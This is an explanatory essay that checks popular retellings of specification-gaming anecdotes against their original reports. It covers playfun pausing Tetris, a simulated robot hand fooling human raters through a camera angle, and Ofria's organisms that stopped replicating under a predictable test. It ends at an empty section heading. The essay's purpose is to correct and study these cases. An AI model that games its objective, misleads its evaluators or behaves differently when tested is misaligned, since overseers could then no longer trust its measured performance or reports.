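Murphy developed playfun on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on the other games with the same settings. In Tetris, it spent several seconds switching between the title screen and a menu before it started a game. It completed no lines, and Murphy describes where it put the pieces as "worse than random", though he doesn't report comparing it with a random player.

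He suggests the objective was partly to blame. Nintendo's version awards a few points for each piece placed, so putting pieces down quickly probably looked like progress. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that most researchers avoid this by using the original scoring rule of one point per completed line. Playfun would have scored zero under that rule.

Play improved very slightly as the stack neared the top of the screen, probably because some of the 40 sequences now reached the end of the game. Playfun paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it.

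Murphy adds, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play." He is joking about the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer reaches that conclusion about nuclear war. The remark is Murphy's own, since playfun output only a list of button presses. Commenters under Hackaday's *Teaching a computer to play Mario seemingly through voodoo* (2013) repeated the joke, and one greeted the film's computer by name.

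### Why pausing scored better than playing on

Playfun could pause only because Murphy had pressed Start while making his recording, so at least one motif contained that button press. In Tetris, Start gets the player through the menus, but during a game it pauses play.

Murphy doesn't print the scores that playfun calculated when it paused Tetris, but he offers an explanation for similar pauses in another game, Bubble Bobble. He writes that a paused game probably looked like modest progress because some bytes kept rising, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. The same explanation fits Tetris, where the learned orderings seemed to include frame counters that climbed smoothly through the whole recording.

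While Murphy was developing the program, the motif for pressing no buttons sometimes gained so much weight that all 40 sequences consisted of doing nothing. He had to limit the weights to stop this.

A hypothetical ordering of two bytes shows how a counter could make pausing score higher than losing. Suppose the first byte is 0 in the menus and 1 during a game, and the second counts seconds. Murphy's recording went from the menus into a game, so learnfun could accept this ordering. If playfun pauses the game for five seconds, the pair rises from (1, 40) to (1, 45). If it places the last piece and the game returns to the menus, the pair falls from (1, 40) to (0, 45), because the first byte is compared first and its drop outweighs any rise in the second.

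No placement of the last piece could prevent the fall, but pausing could. The program faced the same comparison in every later round, since pressing Start again would only have brought back the losing position. It also had to look far enough ahead to reach the bad result. Murphy makes this point about Mario: the program can properly avoid his death only if its longest sequences last longer than the delay before he reappears.

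In Bubble Bobble, Playfun paused the game for about 1,000 frames, until a random new sequence happened to look good, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, there was no good sequence to find, so the game stayed paused, though Murphy doesn't say how long he left the program running.

The pause fits the definition of specification gaming because it kept the measured values up without any progress in the game. The hasty stacking that came before it also fits, if Murphy's explanation is right, but most retellings leave the stacking out.

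### Whether Murphy told it not to lose

An early list of anecdotes, Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, includes the entry "An algorithm pauses the game to never lose at Tetris." A later list, reproduced under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, says the program paused "to avoid losing" and gives its goal as "Maximize score". In about 2018, Kotaku wrote that the AI sought the highest score it could get and paused "to prevent itself from ever losing".

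These phrases describe the effect of the pause well enough, but the original report contradicts them as descriptions of the program's objective. Murphy gave playfun no instruction about losing or surviving, and he didn't make the score its goal. It received learnfun's orderings, some of which probably included the score along with other bytes.

The score alone would not explain the pause. A paused game earns no points, but losing doesn't subtract any, so a program that only maximized its score would gain nothing by pausing unless it searched far enough ahead to reach a new game, where the score resets to zero.

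The version about never losing is attractive partly because pausing would be the perfect strategy for that goal. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* explains that every game of Tetris eventually ends, because some sequences of pieces defeat even the best player. Playfun was losing because it had stacked the pieces badly, not because it had met such a sequence.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (5 August 2026) reinterprets the pause as an example of an AI that loses points for every second it is active but can put itself to sleep. The post, which is at least partly a joke, proposes building such an AI. Murphy's paper contradicts this interpretation too. Playfun's incentive was probably the opposite, since it lost nothing as time passed and the counters would have made waiting look like progress.

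One of the first discussions among people interested in AI safety was more accurate. A forum post from April 2013, *NES-game playing AI*, linked to Murphy's video and fairly treated the pause at the end of the video as a surprising result of the program's objective.

### Whether it learned from many lost games

Playfun searched for good button presses by trying them in a copy of the game. It used no neural network and was not a reinforcement learning agent, since it had no policy that improved with reward. A retelling that calls it a trained agent contradicts the paper, though some accounts only hint that it was trained. Kotaku says that Murphy used high scores "to try to teach" AI programs to play. Slime Mold Time Mold introduces its examples with a quotation about reinforcement learning agents and never explains that playfun worked differently.

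The word "learned" is harder to judge, because learnfun did learn an objective from the recording, and playfun adjusted the weights of its motifs as it played. In the summary of a talk he gave later in 2013, Murphy says that one program works out what "winning" is by watching a person, and the other searches for the buttons that "win" the most. Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, contrasts Murphy's approach with programs that learn to mimic human players. This contrast is accurate for the search but understates the human contribution, since the motifs came from Murphy's own play.

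Murphy's paper states that his results for the other games came from the first time he ran the program on each, so playfun did not lose many games of Tetris and gradually discover that pausing helped. Vice's headline, *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros*, also from 2013, could suggest otherwise, since it could describe a program that practises until it succeeds.

Playfun did reach the end of the game many times in its look-ahead, but it restored the saved state after each attempt. It didn't need to remember earlier losses because it could simulate the coming one. The *WarGames* joke may have added to the confusion, since the computer in the film simulates many wars before it gives up.

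Kotaku also makes the result sound more certain than it was. It says the AI "would" pause before the last piece, as if this happened regularly, but Murphy describes one run. It also states as fact that the points for placing pieces caused the bad stacking, while Murphy offers this explanation only as a possibility.

### Whether it understood defeat

Kotaku writes that the AI paused to prevent itself from losing, which could lead a reader to conclude that it knew what losing was. Slime Mold Time Mold goes further, saying that even the simplest AI "will always be looking for a way to cheat". Murphy also uses words that could suggest a mind. He calls the pause "the only cleverness" in the Tetris run and writes that the pauses in Bubble Bobble suggest the program "knows" all its options are bad. Here, "knows" can refer to the low scores that playfun had calculated for the 40 sequences.

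Any stronger claim needs the kind of evidence that was missing for the boat, and playfun's behaviour in other games counts against such a claim. In Super Mario Bros., Mario finished one level and almost immediately jumped into an easy pit at the start of the next. Murphy thinks this was the best option by playfun's measure, because dying moved Mario back only one screen and the number of lives wasn't part of the objective. In Bubble Bobble, playfun threw away its first few lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner of the screen.

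A player who understood defeat would probably not give up lives so readily. The orderings explain both behaviours, since playfun died when death only slightly lowered its value under them and paused when playing on would have lowered it a lot. The original report therefore does not claim that playfun understood defeat, and a reteller who adds that claim also has to explain why playfun died in the pit.

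### A hobby project at a comic conference

In 2013, Smithsonian magazine's *This Computer Could Soon Beat You At Super Mario Bros* called Murphy "a PhD student in computer science". But he signs himself both "Dr." and "Ph.D." on the first page of the paper. His speaker's biography for *Learnfun and Playfun*, a recorded talk, describes him as a professional software person and a "whimsical research-hobbyist". He had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University for work on programming languages for distributed systems, not on AI.

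The original report mentions no company or university laboratory, and its details suggest a hobby. Murphy spent about six weekends on one difficult passage in Super Mario Bros. and ran the search on his own computer, which he says kept the bedroom warm. Readers could still mistake the program for a university project because Carnegie Mellon's website hosts the paper, just as Duke's copy of the radio paper seems to have misled Hackaday. Slime Mold Time Mold credits the list of examples to DeepMind's safety researchers and doesn't name Murphy, so readers might think playfun was DeepMind's work.

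Murphy presented the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April that features a lot of spoof research. His paper is full of jokes, but it has a disclaimer for that audience: "This work is 100% real." Vice looked for people who said the work was a prank and found none.

Given the venue, individual sentences need careful reading, because some are jokes. The paper also lacks details a stricter venue might have required, such as repeated runs of each game or the scores that led to the pause. Murphy is open about how rushed the work was. He found a serious mistake in how learnfun weighted its orderings while he was writing the paper, and he cut the Bubble Bobble run short partly because of the conference deadline. None of this suggests that he invented the result.

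Anyone who doubts that the program paused Tetris can examine the source code, which Boing Boing's *Solving classic NES games computationally* (2013) linked to along with the paper on 11 April, ten days after the conference. The emulator always responds the same way to the same buttons, and playfun saves its button presses to a file. Replaying that file from the same starting point should therefore reproduce the Tetris game exactly, including the pause.

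Another run might turn out differently, because playfun builds its sequences partly at random. Running it many times would show how often it pauses. To test the explanation, a programmer could remove every ordering that contains a frame counter or music position and run it again. If playfun then stopped pausing, the counters were probably the reason it paused. If it still paused, the drop in other values at the end of the game would be the more likely reason.

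## Simulated robots retold as physical robots that deceived people

In June 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand whose training depended on people's judgements. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was grasping it. Retellings of this and similar cases can mislead by making a simulated robot sound physical or by treating someone's mistaken judgement as the result of a deliberate lie.

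### How people's choices become a reward

The hand appears in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post that accompanied a research paper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper, sets out the method that Amodei described to Wiblin. People compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose one, call a tie or say that they can't compare the two. A neural network called the reward model predicts their choices, and the agent trains on those predictions. The reward model keeps adjusting to new choices while the agent trains.

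The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the model's estimate of the probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Suppose clip 1 shows the hand in front of the object and clip 2 shows it to one side. On a flat screen, clip 1 looks like a grasp, so the rater picks it. If the clips' total predicted rewards, R₁ and R₂, were both 0, the model had predicted a 50% chance of that choice. Training on the choice raises R₁ above R₂, and a lead of 2 brings the prediction to 88%. After many such choices, the model predicts a high reward whenever the hand is between the camera and the object, and the policy learns to put it there.

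Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 88% probability to 84%. This accounts for careless mistakes, which favour neither clip, but not for errors caused by a misleading camera angle. Such an angle pushes every rater towards the same wrong answer, so the model learns the mistake as a preference.

This can happen without the agent knowing about the raters. In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model uses the agent's observations and actions, while the person judges a video. If OpenAI trained the hand the same way, the agent could have learned which positions earned a reward without receiving the video that misled people.

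### One sentence and one animation

The paper doesn't include a grasping task. Its eight robot tasks all run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and involve movements such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum. The instructions to raters describe "an AI controlling a virtual robot" and tell them to judge only what they can see in the clip.

The blog post describes the hand's behaviour in one sentence and shows it in one animation. Another sentence gives the remedy, which was to add thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. The animation that illustrates the problem already contains these lines, and the post doesn't explain why. It also omits how many people rated the hand, how many comparisons they made, how often the problem occurred and whether the hand later learned to grasp.

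OpenAI's sentence calls the machine only "a robot". Earlier in the post, the team says it tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, so the hand was almost certainly simulated too, but someone who sees the sentence on its own can't tell. Other early coverage was clearer that the robots were simulated. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) mentions "simulated robotics tasks", and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a "simulated robot" that does backflips.

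### A mistaken rating and a lie

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems mislead people, keeps the word "simulated" but presents the grasping hand as an example of a system that learned to deceive its reviewers. It credits the case to Christiano and colleagues, whose paper does not include it. The table compares this version with OpenAI's and two more recent ones.

| Account | The robot | Effect on the raters | Detail not in OpenAI's post |
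|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "A robot", in a post about simulated tasks | Some policies "trick the evaluators" | – |
| *AI Deception* | A simulated robot | The AI learned to deceive them | The hand had never touched the ball |
| Dharna and colleagues | A robot that people watched on a screen | The agent exploited their single viewpoint | Raters judged whether the robot was holding the object |
| Rogero | A "digital claw" | It "fools a human observer" | – |

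The added details are small. The hand may never have touched the ball, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Dharna and colleagues describe a yes-or-no judgement instead of a choice between two clips, but they also quote OpenAI's account, so readers can check the source.

The table also shows that a retelling can correctly describe the robot as simulated and still add an intent to deceive. Rogero and *AI Deception* both do this. A retelling could also wrongly describe a physical arm but correctly explain that the raters misjudged its distance from the object.

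OpenAI's own verb, "trick", suggests a lie. As with the boat, showing that the agent meant to mislead anyone would take evidence that it represented what people wanted or believed. OpenAI could have looked for such evidence by moving the camera after training, but its post reports no such test. If the hand had stayed where it was, the policy had learned only a position. If the hand had moved in front of the camera again without further training, the policy must have used some information about the viewpoint, though not necessarily about the person watching.

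### Towers, poles and arms

Several older simulated cases are also easy to picture as machines in a laboratory. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims, in work from 1994, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for useful limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

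Taller creatures could score higher just by falling over. Suppose the score depends on how far the middle of the body moves, and a tower of height h topples without sliding. Its middle moves sideways by h/2, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20 per second. Doubling the height doubles the score, even if the creature never moves a joint. Sims removed this advantage by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

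Peter Krcah had a similar problem in a different simulator, where he evolved creatures to jump. He first rewarded creatures for the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started lowest. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy "head". The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air and improved its score almost tenfold without a jump.

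These towers and poles exploited the score but not a fault in the simulated physics, since a real tower would fall over too. Some of Sims's other creatures could have worked only in a simulator. Some swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the program's errors accumulated during fast movements. Others shot into the air after knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in how the program handled collisions.

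Lehman and colleagues sometimes use the word "robots" for things that existed only in software. A caption calls simulated soft-bodied creatures "vibrating robots", and another anecdote describes "robotic operatives" that walked up walls. The operatives were characters in the video game NERO, and a bug in the game's engine let them climb. A reteller who wrote that robots had learned to walk up walls would change few words but lead readers to picture physical robots.

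Simulated robot arms are even easier to mistake for physical ones. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for an arm called OSCAR-6 in a modified simulator when they noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The simulated arm reached its target anyway by repeatedly swinging its elbow away slowly and then back quickly, which turned the whole robot a little each time.

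In another experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues wanted an arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the gripper so it couldn't open, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart, so the arm could grip the box again. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether this arm was simulated, so a reteller would have to check the original paper.

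### Programs that "played dead"

Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, and involved no robots, simulated or physical. An organism that performed certain tasks ran its code faster and so made copies sooner. Ofria wanted to isolate how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to keep them from evolving to replicate faster.

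Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the others. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

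The procedure favoured this response without the organisms needing to know that a test existed. Suppose 1,000 mutants are faster than their parents, and one of them, by chance, also stops copying itself when it receives the test's inputs. The system eliminates the other 999. The survivor returns to the main population, where the inputs are different, and outbreeds its neighbours.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards if it passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

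Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms were "in effect" playing dead, and put "playing dead" in quotation marks. A later version of *AI Deception*, published in the journal *Patterns*, leaves out these qualifications. A passage from it, quoted by Endward23 (2024) on a forum, calls the organisms "AI agents" and says they reproduced quickly when "not under observation". But Ofria was observing the main population too, which is how he noticed the rising rates. The organisms responded to different inputs, not to whether anyone was watching. The passage also says he intended them to reproduce slowly, but he only wanted to stop their reproduction from speeding up.

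An article on FinTech Weekly adds a purpose by saying that the organisms played dead "in order to trick a test". It quotes Peter Park, who co-wrote the survey, warning that an AI system "could just be pretending to be safe in the test". The warning is reasonable, because a test with predictable inputs can favour systems that behave differently elsewhere. However, Ofria's test measured replication speed, not safety, and "pretending" suggests a plan, though selection could produce the behaviour without one.

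Founding Fuel's *When AI Cheats Its Creators* says a team at MIT observed this "new form of deception" in May 2024. But Ofria worked at Michigan State University, and Lehman and colleagues had published the anecdote six years earlier. Park worked at MIT and the survey came out in *Patterns* that month, so the article probably mistook the survey's date and institution for the experiment's. It also tells the story just after one about OpenAI's o1, so readers might imagine a language model instead of a tiny self-copying program.

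### What deception meant in Lausanne

Researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, did use real robots in work on deceptive signals, but only after the signals had evolved in simulation. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied colonies of ten robots that looked for food in a square arena. The food and a "poison" source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Robots gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light that the others could see.

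Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, so a robot that attracted others to it could lose points. The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best colonies. Signalling helped when the robots in a colony were identical and selection favoured the best colonies. In 12 of 20 repeats, robots mostly lit up near the food and approached blue light, and in the other eight they mostly lit up near the poison.

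Deceptive signalling evolved only among unrelated robots selected as individuals. They tended to shine when far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 repeats robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues measured attraction by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a shining one and checking whether it moved closer. Colonies of these robots did worse than similar colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

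Floreano and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In early generations the robots shone blue light at random, and most of the light was at the food because the robots gathered there. Selection therefore favoured robots that approached blue light. Once they did, a robot that shone elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

"Deceptive" here describes the signal's effect on other robots, and no person was fooled. Each controller multiplied ten inputs by 30 evolved weights to set the speed of two tracks and switch the light on or off. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, calls the result "functionally deceptive" and notes that such behaviour can emerge even in simple systems.

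All 500 generations evolved in simulation. The team then loaded an evolved controller into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones. Running the whole experiment on physical robots would have been impractical. Each trial lasted a minute, and each of 100 colonies had ten trials per generation. With one set of ten robots, a generation would have taken about 17 hours and 500 generations almost a year. Running all four combinations of relatedness and selection 20 times each would have taken about 76 years.

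The follow-up study used the same kind of simulation and reports no new test on physical robots. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how well blue light revealed the direction of the food. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If those proportions are p₁ to p₄,

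H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

The measure I shows how well the light indicates the food's direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When the robots' signalling could evolve, I peaked at a modest 0.12 in generation 16. That is roughly the value if the food lies in the brightest quarter half the time, in each of the next two a fifth of the time, and in the dimmest a tenth of the time.

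The robots then evolved to shine less, especially near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never shone there. This hid information from competitors without sending a false signal. Lehman and colleagues add, citing only a personal communication, that some robots kept their lights on and drove behind the food, where others couldn't see them.

Neither study is a clear case of specification gaming. The score rewarded robots for feeding, and the researchers had created competition for food to see how it would affect communication.

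### How the simulation became 1,000 robots

The researchers' own summaries made the simulation easy to miss. The abstracts of both papers refer to experimental evolution with "robots" and don't mention that it took place in software. The abstract of *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) uses the same shorthand.

Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, opens with ten robots competing for food "in a Swiss laboratory" and never mentions a simulator. Most of its other details are accurate, including the 100 groups of ten robots. Popular Science (2009), which credits Yong's blog, instead describes 1,000 robots in ten groups. It also says that the first generation was instructed to light up on finding food, which makes the later robots sound as though they had rebelled. Mitri and colleagues started with random genes,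 so the first robots had no such instructions.

Abrams went further in describing the hardware in *Discover* magazine's *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, writing that food charged the robots' batteries, poison drained them, and the researchers downloaded new code into the machines to create each generation. Abrams also wrote that some "heroes" died to save the others. In the 2007 paper, food and poison only changed a robot's score, and every trial had the same fixed length, so no robot died. The heroes were presumably robots that shone near the poison. Floreano may have encouraged this reading when he told Abrams they were like an animal that warns others of a predator and gets eaten.

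Early retellings also added intent. Zimmer (2007) promises "cruel deception" in the opening line of *Evolving Robotspeak*, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* says that the robots learned to "signal lies about the poison". In both articles, the victims are still other robots. Duncan (2007), in *Robots Evolve to Deceive*, jokes that future robots might push humanity aside, perhaps after deceiving us with their blue lights. A reader who forgot that Duncan was joking could remember the article as a story about robots that deceive people.

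### What changes on a real machine

Whether a robot was real matters most when its behaviour depends on a fault in the simulator. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. The search almost immediately found solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The program therefore scored these stops as gentle, although on a real carrier such a violent stop could have killed the pilot.

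The grasping hand's result did not depend on such a fault, because a camera flattens a real scene too. A physical arm filmed from one angle might well get the same mistaken ratings. But a person standing beside it could look from other angles, so a story in which the arm fools people in the room is a much stronger claim about the limits of human supervision. The story also implies that the developers were running a badly trained machine near people.

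Behaviour learned in simulation can work on hardware, as it did for the Lausanne robots. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes Dactyl, which was trained entirely in simulation and then manipulated objects with a physical hand. Readers could easily confuse that hand with the simulated one from a year earlier. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling recalled being "kind of amazed" that the 2018 system worked.

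Transferring behavior from a simulation to a physical robot usually takes deliberate effort. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes varying friction, delays and sensor noise during training so that a controller would not depend on one exact version of the simulation. A controller that relied on a particular simulator error would probably fail under these variations, but one that put a hand in front of a camera might still work. OpenAI's 2017 post doesn't report trying the camera trick on a physical arm.

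## How lists of anecdotes pass on and correct these stories

The boat race, the grasping hand and the paused game of Tetris all appear in a public list of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted in April 2018. The list began with 30 examples, and anyone can submit more through an online form. People often take examples from this list instead of the original reports, so a mistake in one entry can spread widely. But nearly every entry cites a source, which readers can check to catch mistakes.

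### How the collectors worked

Krakovna built the list largely from earlier ones by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Krakovna put their examples into a common format, shortened or clarified some summaries, and left out behaviour that was merely surprising. Kotaku quotes Krakovna as limiting the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Krakovna had spent around ten hours on the list by the time it had about 50 examples. That is about 12 minutes per example, which is enough to judge whether a summary fits the definition but rarely enough to check it against a technical paper.

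*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list saved in April 2024, has 62 entries. Each has a title, a short description, the original authors and source, and usually a credit for whoever pointed it out. Unlike this copy, the list reproduced as *Goal Misgeneralisation* has a column for what the designers wanted. For Tetris, it gives the goal as "Maximize score", which Murphy never set. An extra column can therefore introduce an error if whoever fills it in has not read the original report.

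Lehman and colleagues set out to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". They issued an open call for stories and made the contributors of accepted stories co-authors of the paper. They kept 32 anecdotes and thanked the people who sent others they could not include.

A researcher who ran an experiment can correct a wrong number or point out that a robot was simulated. But that researcher also has a stake in the story and is sometimes recalling events from decades earlier. Karl Sims, for example, evolved his falling creatures 24 years before "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" came out.

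The paper is less reliable about Thompson's tone discriminator, which it mentions only for comparison after an anecdote from Babak Hodjat about a surprisingly compact program. It describes the discriminator as a circuit that worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab", but in Thompson's tests the circuit made only occasional errors several degrees outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. The paper also presents electromagnetic coupling as the established reason that unconnected cells mattered, although Thompson had offered it as one possibility.

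### What one line leaves out

The short descriptions in the 2024 copy omit details that can change the meaning of a case.

| Entry | Wording in the list | What the fuller account adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | "instead makes a radio" | Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators |
| Logic gate | "a disconnected logic gate that was necessary for it to function" | The circuit did the job Thompson wanted |
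| Playing dumb | Organisms keep "slipping through the test environment" | Ofria eventually found a fix that worked |
| Program repair – files | "learns to delete the target output files" | One program deleted the files, and all its rivals got perfect scores too |
| Impossible superposition | "superimposes all the carbon atoms" | After the physicists fixed this, the search broke another physical law |

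In the file-deletion case, Lehman and colleagues describe a system that scored a population of candidate programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. When one program deleted those files, a flaw in the test gave every program full marks, so most of the high scorers had done nothing unusual. "Learns to delete" suggests that the search gradually acquired a skill, but a single deletion was enough to produce all the perfect scores.

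The one-line entry on carbon atoms leaves out the second of two errors that the search exploited. William Punch was working with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the search then exploited a different error in it, and they ended the collaboration. Leaving this out makes the problem sound like a bug that someone could simply fix, and readers don't learn that closing one loophole may expose another.

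The descriptions also use the word "robot" for both physical and simulated machines. The line-following robot was a physical machine built from Lego, and the pancake-making robot is labelled as simulated. The entry for the grasping hand doesn't indicate which it was.

The descriptions in these lists give little sense of how strong the evidence is. According to one entry, which includes no caveat, a genetic algorithm learned to identify images from where they were stored on a hard drive. Its source is a comment on Hacker News. Another entry, about a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back, comes from a tweet. Both stories may be true, but a comment and a tweet are much weaker evidence than a paper with data. Readers can see this in the source column, but people who copy only the description lose that information.

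### The boat race in seven versions

The story of the boat is easy to trace from OpenAI's blog post to recent reports because most accounts describe the boat's behaviour in a single clause.

| Year | Account | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI | "repeatedly knock over three targets" |
| 2018 | Krakovna, quoted by Kotaku | "repeatedly hitting the same reward targets instead of actually playing the game" |
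| 2020 | Krakovna and colleagues | "going in circles and hitting the same green blocks over and over again" |
| 2022 | Skalse and colleagues | "spins in circles collecting powerups instead of following the race track" |
| 2024 copy | *Specification Gaming Examples* | "goes in a circle hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race" |
| 2026 | Rogero | "speeds in circles collecting powerups instead of completing a virtual race" |
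| Undated | AI Incident Database | "did not act in the way intended to complete a videogame" |

All seven agree on the central point, that the boat did not do what its designers wanted. The later wordings all omit both the number of targets and the 20 percent lead over human players. Omitting the lead may do little harm, since it is hard to interpret without knowing more about the players.

The phrase "instead of actually playing the game" is slightly inaccurate, because the agent was collecting points under the game's rules. Krakovna later replaced or shortened this wording, and the list's "instead of finishing the race" is more accurate.

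The 2020 version changes how the reward worked. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting the blocks. Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. It can be done safely by giving each situation s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adding

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and a boat goes from A to B to C and back to A. Its extra reward is

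[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

The boat gains nothing by circling under this kind of shaping, so the shaping doesn't lead it away from the race. The points in CoastRunners didn't follow the rule, because the boat earned more of them with each lap of the lagoon.

The boat illustrates this danger well, but the description implies that OpenAI added the points to a separate reward for finishing. In the 2016 post, the game's score was the only reward.

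Rogero's report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September 2026, opens its account of early cases with the boat, the grasping hand and a simulated walker. For all three, it cites only the 2020 post. Its wording also resembles the post's description of the video clip, in which a boat "speeds around the marina collecting green blocks". But Rogero's word "powerups" doesn't appear in the post. Rogero may have taken it from Skalse and colleagues or another account, or simply chosen it as a natural name for things a player collects.

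The walker story passed through even more sources. It comes from a 2019 YouTube video by Code Bullet, in which a simulated figure slides along on folded legs. According to Krakovna's list, the figure pushed one leg into the other and exploited a fault in the physics software. In the 2020 post, it "figured out how to hook its legs together", and Rogero writes that it exploits a simulator bug "to scoot horizontally". Rogero correctly introduces the cases as examples that DeepMind researchers had chronicled, but a reader could easily assume that DeepMind had run the experiments.

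### Wrong sources for the hand and Eurisko

The list's entry for the grasping hand pairs the title of Christiano and colleagues' paper with a link to OpenAI's blog post, but only the post includes the example. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues credited the paper alone. This could explain why *AI Deception* made the same mistake three years later, though it may have done so independently. In between, Skalse and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2017 post, so not every later account repeated the error.

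The wording changed as well. In the list, the hand "pretends to grasp an object" in order "to trick the human evaluator", which presents the evaluator's mistake as something the hand intended. In Skalse and colleagues' version, the hand tricks the reward model instead, which is misleading in a different way, because it was the people who had misjudged the clips.

Rogero's retelling also restored a detail by calling the machine a "digital claw", which shows that it existed only in software. The list calls it a "robot hand", and Skalse and colleagues call it a "robot". Rogero could have learned this detail without going back to OpenAI, because the 2020 post describes the hand in its animation as simulated.

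Both Eurisko entries have problems with their sources. The H59 entry gives Johnson's 1984 article as the original source, although Lenat had published the story earlier. It also describes a rule inside the program as a "game-playing agent". The war game entry lists Lenat as the author and 1983 as the date but uses the title and link of Johnson's article.

That entry says Eurisko won two years in a row with fleets such as "a very large number of stationary and defenseless ships". Neither of Lenat's fleets fits this description, since most of the 1981 ships were armoured and most of the 1982 ships were very fast. The entry links to a journalist's account, so readers would have to look further to find Lenat's paper.

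### An experiment and a legend filed as incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files the boat race as Incident 65. Its summary alleges that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI", although OpenAI had called the behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game". The summary's wording probably comes from a template for cases in which a company releases a product that hurts someone.

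The page also has several sets of classifications, and not all of them match the original report. One set, assigned by software, lists the risk under "Post-deployment" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But OpenAI described a training experiment and an internal benchmark, and the agent was pursuing the score OpenAI had given it as a goal. An older set more accurately labels the problem "Specification" and the system "Software only".

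Researchers can use these labels to count incidents. Someone counting failures after deployment would include Incident 65, even though the boat existed only in OpenAI's experiments. They would have to read the only attached report, OpenAI's own post, to find the mistake.

The database even lists the tank legend, as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. One of the three reports attached to it is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which argues against the story. The database's copy of that page begins with the collected versions of the story, several of which tell it as fact, while the original page opens with the conclusion that the incident probably never happened. A careful reader can find the correction, but someone who only counts incidents would include an event with no known original report.

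The database keeps a full copy of OpenAI's post about the boat, including the assumption about the score and the remedies that shorter accounts omit. OpenAI has since moved the post to a new address, and could also edit or delete it. With the stored copy, readers could still compare the original wording with later retellings.

### Links, credits and disputed entries

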